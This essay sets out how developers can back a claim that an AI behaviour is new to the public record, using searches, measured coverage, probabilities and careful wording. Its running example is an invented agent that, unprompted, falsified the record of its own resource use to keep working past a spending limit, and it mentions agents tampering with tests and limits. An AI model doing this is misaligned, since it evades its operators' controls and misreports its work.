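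The developers first write down what they think is new, which is that a language model agent, without being told to, altered the record of the resources it had used and so kept working past its limit. They also need a rule for deciding which earlier cases match. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) describes a program that does something similar for research proposals. It splits each proposal into one to four claims, labels each claim as a problem, method, resource or result, and compares it only with earlier claims of the same type. The developers split their own claim into three parts, and an earlier case matches only if nobody told the agent to do it, the agent altered a record of its own resource use, and it kept working as a result. The limit can be on time, tokens or money, and cases from safety tests count. A case in which an agent persuaded its operator to increase its budget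 does not.

The comparison record consists of public reports in English up to December 1, 2026: research papers, system cards, two incident collections and the bug trackers of five popular agent programs. The starting estimate is a 0.6 probability that this record contains a precedent. Agents have often tampered with tests, and spending limits are common, but few agents can write to the file that enforces the limit. Someone else might reasonably have chosen 0.4 or 0.8.

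They then test their search on 20 known cases, supplied by colleagues elsewhere, of agents tampering with something meant to check or limit them. The search finds 17 of the 20, a coverage of 0.85. When they search for the spending trick, they find no match, which lowers the probability of a precedent from 0.6 to about 0.18.

Twenty items are too few to estimate the coverage precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.97, and if the coverage is 0.62, the probability that a precedent exists is still 0.36. So the developers have fair evidence that the behaviour is new to the public record, but they could easily be wrong.

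### Changing the description or adding a search

A journalist would probably shorten the description, which changes the answer.

| Description | Starting probability of a precedent | After an empty search, coverage 0.85 | After an empty search, coverage 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered the record of its resource use and kept working | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Got past a limit on its resources by any means | 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
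| Tampered with something meant to control it | 1 | Not empty | Not empty |

The bottom row needs no calculation, because the 20 test cases are all precedents. The middle row may be too pessimistic, because a description that broad probably has several precedents, and the search would have to miss them all. Even so, the developers' own test cases would disprove a headline saying that an AI "broke free of its limits for the first time".

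A second search could help with the original description. Suppose another team searches forums and code repositories, using a method it chose without seeing which test cases the first search had missed. It finds 16 of the 20 cases, including one of the three that the first search missed, and no match for the spending trick. Together the two searches find 18 of the 20, a coverage of 0.9, which puts the probability of a precedent at 0.13. If coverage is about 0.68, the lower end of the interval for 18 out of 20, the probability is 0.32. Multiplying the two miss rates would give a 0.15 × 0.2, or 3%, chance of both searches missing a precedent, and lower the probability of a precedent to 0.04. But that assumes the searches miss things independently, and here the second search missed two of the three cases that the first had missed and only two of the 17 that the first had found.

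Multiplying the two searches' miss rates would have made the claim look about three times as safe as the combined score does. The combined score counts what the searches find together, so it doesn't assume that their misses are independent, but three cases are too few to show how strongly the misses are related.

### From a probability to a sentence

A claim can be worded more strongly or more weakly than its evidence supports. *RINI* (2026) has a language model judge only the wording, ignoring whether the claim is true. The scale has four levels, from any contribution beyond repeating known work up to "firstness, superiority, uniqueness, or field-level novelty". A similar scale for AI behaviour can set out what evidence each wording needs.

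| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "We did not look for earlier cases" | None |
| "We had not seen this before" | A check of the speakers' own records, or a statement that they relied on memory |
| "We found no earlier case in these sources by this date" | A search that other people could repeat, with a matching rule fixed beforehand |
| "This is probably new to the public record" | The same, with measured coverage and a probability of a precedent below one half even at the lower limit |
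| "This is very probably new to the public record" | The same, with a probability below 0.05 at the lower limit |
| "No precedent exists" | A complete record that somebody has searched completely, or a proof that there could be no precedent |

The cut-offs of one half and 0.05 are conventions, and a claimant who prefers others can state them. The developers can use the fourth wording, since 0.32 is below one half, but not the fifth. From a starting probability of 0.6, the fifth would require the search to find every one of at least 104 test cases (or 84 with a one-sided limit).

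The last wording is hardly ever justified for behaviour in the world at large. It can be right for a claim about a narrow record, such as whether an exact sentence occurs in a fully indexed training set. A company that has checked every entry in its incident log can also say that the log contains no earlier case, although some cases may not have been logged.

The scale omits "to our knowledge" because the phrase could mean any of the first three entries. A reader can't tell whether the speaker spent a month searching or never looked.

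The developers should also report near matches. *pAI/MSc* (2026), which describes an AI system for research on machine learning theory, gives each claim one of four statuses: open, partial, known, or known in an equivalent form. The system starts by assuming the claim is already known and looks for evidence of this. If it finds the claim is known, it must reformulate the contribution or show that the existing result doesn't cover it. Suppose the developers came across a report of an agent that reset a timer during a test, and the report doesn't make clear whether somebody had suggested this to the agent. "Partial" would suit that case, and leaving it out would make the behaviour look more isolated than it may be.

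Their announcement could read: "We found no earlier public report of an agent altering the record of its own resource use, without being told to, so that it could keep working past a limit. We searched the sources listed below up to December 1, 2026. We think the behaviour is probably new to the public record, but there is roughly a one in eight chance, perhaps as high as one in three, that we missed a report." This is longer than "first ever", but a reader can check it.

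### What to report

Medical researchers have had detailed rules for describing searches for years, and *PRISMA-S* (2021), one set of such rules, was written because descriptions of literature searches were often poor. The EQUATOR Network's *7. Search* asks systematic reviewers to give the full search for every database, line by line, and to justify limits such as date or language. A claim about AI behaviour needs this and some further information:

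- the description, the comparison record and the matching rule, with the date on which the claimants fixed them
- every source searched, the period it covered, the exact queries, the languages and the date of each search
- the version and prompt of any language model that helped to search or judge matches
- the test cases, where they came from, and which ones the search missed
- the starting probability and the reason for it
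- the near matches, with links and the reason for rejecting each
- how many other behaviours the team screened, and how many of them had precedents
- the logs and prompts that bear on whether the agent acted without instructions
- the name of a person who will receive reports of precedents

If some of this is confidential or dangerous to publish, a company could show the logs to an outside reviewer and publish the reviewer's name and conclusion. The queries and the list of sources are rarely secret.

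### Journals that bar the word "first"

Some scientific journals have dealt with doubtful claims of priority by banning them. *To the Best of Our Knowledge* (Strauss, 1993), an editorial in the *Journal of Nuclear Medicine*, announced that the journal would formalize a ban it had applied unofficially for three years. Strauss's main argument is that knowing what is first requires complete knowledge of the world's medical literature, which hardly anyone has. In Strauss's view, historians can decide later who was first, and adding "to our knowledge" only puts "a lamentable note" into a report that didn't need the claim.

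PNAS (2020), the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, had a similar rule in its instructions to authors: "Statements of novelty and priority are not permitted in the text."

Claims to be first have become more common in other fields. *Self-promotion and the need to be first in science* (2021) searched the titles and abstracts of 742,993 articles in 176 journals, mostly in ecology and environmental biology, for the words "the first". The researchers read each occurrence in context and counted 42,585 claims of novelty, equal to 5.7% of the articles. Phrases such as "to the best of our knowledge" came to 0.81%. In the leading journals, the share of articles claiming to be first rose by about one percentage point every five years, and the researchers project that it will reach roughly 15% by 2050.

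The projection just extends a straight line. The early part of that line is doubtful, because the survey found only one use of "the first" in the 51,227 articles from before 1990. Ecologists surely used those two words more often, so the database probably held few abstracts from those years. The survey also didn't check whether any of the claims were true. The 5.7% figure is probably too low for novelty claims in general, since there are many other ways to make one. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) lists 282 three-word phrases that signal novelty, including "presents a novel" and "previously unrecognized role".

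A ban is easy for editors to enforce, whereas checking a claim properly can take days. Authors lose little, because the publication date already establishes who published first. *On Publication Strategies. Another Advice to a Beginning Scientist* points out that James Watson and Francis Crick did not use the word "first" in their paper on the structure of DNA. Their understated sentence about how DNA might copy itself made the point anyway.

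That example also shows that a ban doesn't stop authors from implying novelty. Readers then get the impression that the work is new, but no account of a search for precedents. PNAS still selected papers for "exceptional scientific importance", so authors had as much reason as before to make their work look new.

In a letter to an author in December 2020, the editors of the journal Obstetrics & Gynecology discouraged claims to be first but allowed them if the paper described a systematic search and gave its search engine, terms, dates and languages. They did not permit a claim based only on the author's "level of awareness".

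This rule would probably have prevented an error described in *Citation Etiquette in Biomedical Publications* (Summers and Kaminski, 2002). A 1989 case report said that, to its authors' knowledge, it was the first of a patient whose spleen ruptured during treatment with streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots. Another team had reported such a case twelve years earlier. Summers and Kaminski found the earlier report by searching MEDLINE for "streptokinase" and "splenic rupture", and also found it under those headings in the printed index for 1978. Anyone who had to write down a search would likely have tried those two terms.

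For claims about AI, the middle course seems better than a ban. Companies announce most of these behaviours on their own websites, where journal editors can't enforce a ban. Regulators and other developers, who can't wait for historians, want to know whether their existing tests cover the behaviour, and a documented search helps them find out. The rule should also include a test of the search on known cases, because a developer could describe a 13-gram search of its training data perfectly and still have missed almost all of the semantic duplicates.

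### The costs of being wrong

A claimant who calls an old behaviour new takes credit from whoever reported it earlier, and can also mislead forecasters. If the spending trick seems to have first appeared in December 2026, forecasters may attribute it to the latest model's abilities. But if a much weaker agent did the same thing in 2024, the ability is older, and they should ask why people are only now noticing it, or whether it has become more common. A critic can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a new behaviour as old.

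It can also waste research effort. *False Novelty in Antibacterial Natural-Product Discovery* (Al-Hamoud, 2026) reviews antibiotics that chemists mistakenly thought were new. In one case, about 55 years passed before anyone showed that alboverticillin, reported in 1958, and triculamin, reported in 1967, were the same substance. Al-Hamoud argues that chemists should check for known compounds before they spend money working out a structure, when correction is cheapest. The review covers only eleven cases, chosen as clear examples, so it can't show how common the problem is.

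The second mistake, false deflation, can lead people to ignore a real change. An agent that falsifies its accounts and an older program that crashed its opponents at noughts and crosses match only under a very coarse description, such as "cheating", yet a critic might cite the older program to argue that the agent's behaviour isn't new. Even a close match may not justify dismissing the behaviour, because an agent that does something in half of its runs presents a different problem from one that did it once in 10,000.

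The costs can be compared with a short calculation. Let *q* be the probability that a precedent exists, *A* the cost of treating an old behaviour as new, and *B* the cost of treating a new behaviour as old. Treating it as new has the lower expected cost when

*qA* < (1 − *q*)*B*

In the invented case, *q* is about 0.13, so the developers should treat the behaviour as new unless *A* is more than about 6.7 times *B*. If *q* is 0.32, the limit is about 2.1 times. For the company's safety team, *A* may be a few days of unnecessary investigation and *B* a missed warning, so the team should investigate at either value of *q*. For a press release that claims a historic first, *A* may be far larger than *B*, because the company can report the event just as well without that claim. The same evidence can therefore be enough to justify an investigation without being enough to justify claiming a historic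 first. *A* and *B* should not affect the stated probability.

### Who has to prove it

Whoever claims a first in a paper or an announcement is responsible for checking the claim. Summers and Kaminski place this responsibility "solely" on the authors, though they expect editors to try to catch errors. The same applies when the idea came from a machine. The ACL, the main association for computational linguistics research, tells authors who develop what looks like a new idea from a model's output to search the literature for earlier work and cite it.

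Once the claimants have published a documented search, a critic who calls the behaviour old should have to name the precedent, since a critic who knows of one can produce it. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for the association's conferences, tells reviewers to replace "the contribution is not novel" with the names of highly similar earlier works. Since October 2024, it has let authors report reviews that call their work "not novel" without giving references. NeurIPS (2026), a large machine learning conference, also asks reviewers to provide references and point to the existing mechanism.

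ACL Rolling Review expects authors to know only highly relevant work published at least three months before the submission deadline. That is a reasonable rule for deciding whether they were careless, but a paper that appeared a week before theirs is still a precedent.

No one should have to prove that something alarming is new before a safety team investigates it. Anyone who cites an earlier case as a reason not to investigate should show that the case matches and that the safeguards that dealt with it are still in place. Journalists can't do a full search before a deadline, but they can ask the company where it looked for precedents and, if it doesn't answer, attribute the word "first" to the company.

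### Correcting the claim

Suppose a user sends the developers a link to a 2025 bug report three months after the announcement. The report describes an agent that lowered its count of tokens used, without being asked, and carried on working. It calls this a "counter reset problem", a phrase none of the queries would have matched. The incident meets all three parts of the matching rule, so the claim was wrong.

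The developers should put a dated note at the top of the announcement that links to the bug report and names the person who found it, and they should keep the original wording available. They should also correct the claim wherever they repeated it, including on social media, where most people probably read it. Google DeepMind's researchers published an addendum when a reader found a precedent for one of Aletheia's results, and OpenAI withdrew its statement that there had been no progress for a decade.

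Without old versions, nobody can tell what the claimants said and when. *Priority of discovery in the life sciences* argues that a discovery should have a time stamp and a permanent place of publication, and notes that only a handful of journals showed the public how a manuscript had changed during review. A company's web page is a worse record because the company can rewrite it at any time. A public archive that keeps every dated version would solve this problem cheaply.

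The developers might try to save their claim by narrowing it, arguing that their agent was still the first to change a record of money because the agent in the bug report changed a count of tokens. That may be true, but their own rule treated the two as equivalent. They should therefore present the narrower claim as a new one, say that the precedent prompted it, and explain why the difference matters.

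People who find precedents also need somewhere to report them, with no early deadline. In 2020, PNAS had an address for correction requests, but it accepted letters about an article only within six months of publication. Summers and Kaminski's letter about the ruptured spleen appeared thirteen years after the mistaken claim. Al-Hamoud suggests that chemists under-report rediscoveries because rediscoveries are harder to publish than new compounds, though this is only a hypothesis. If the same is true in AI, a two-minute form would bring in precedents that nobody would write a paper about. The incident databases could host the form, with an entry for each public claim to be first and a space below it for earlier cases.

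People should be able to use the same page to object to supposed precedents. If somebody later discovers that the user in the bug report had told the agent to reset the counter, the case fails the first part of the rule, and the developers can restore their claim with another dated note. They should also add queries about counters and resets to their search method, and test the new version on cases they didn't use to revise it.
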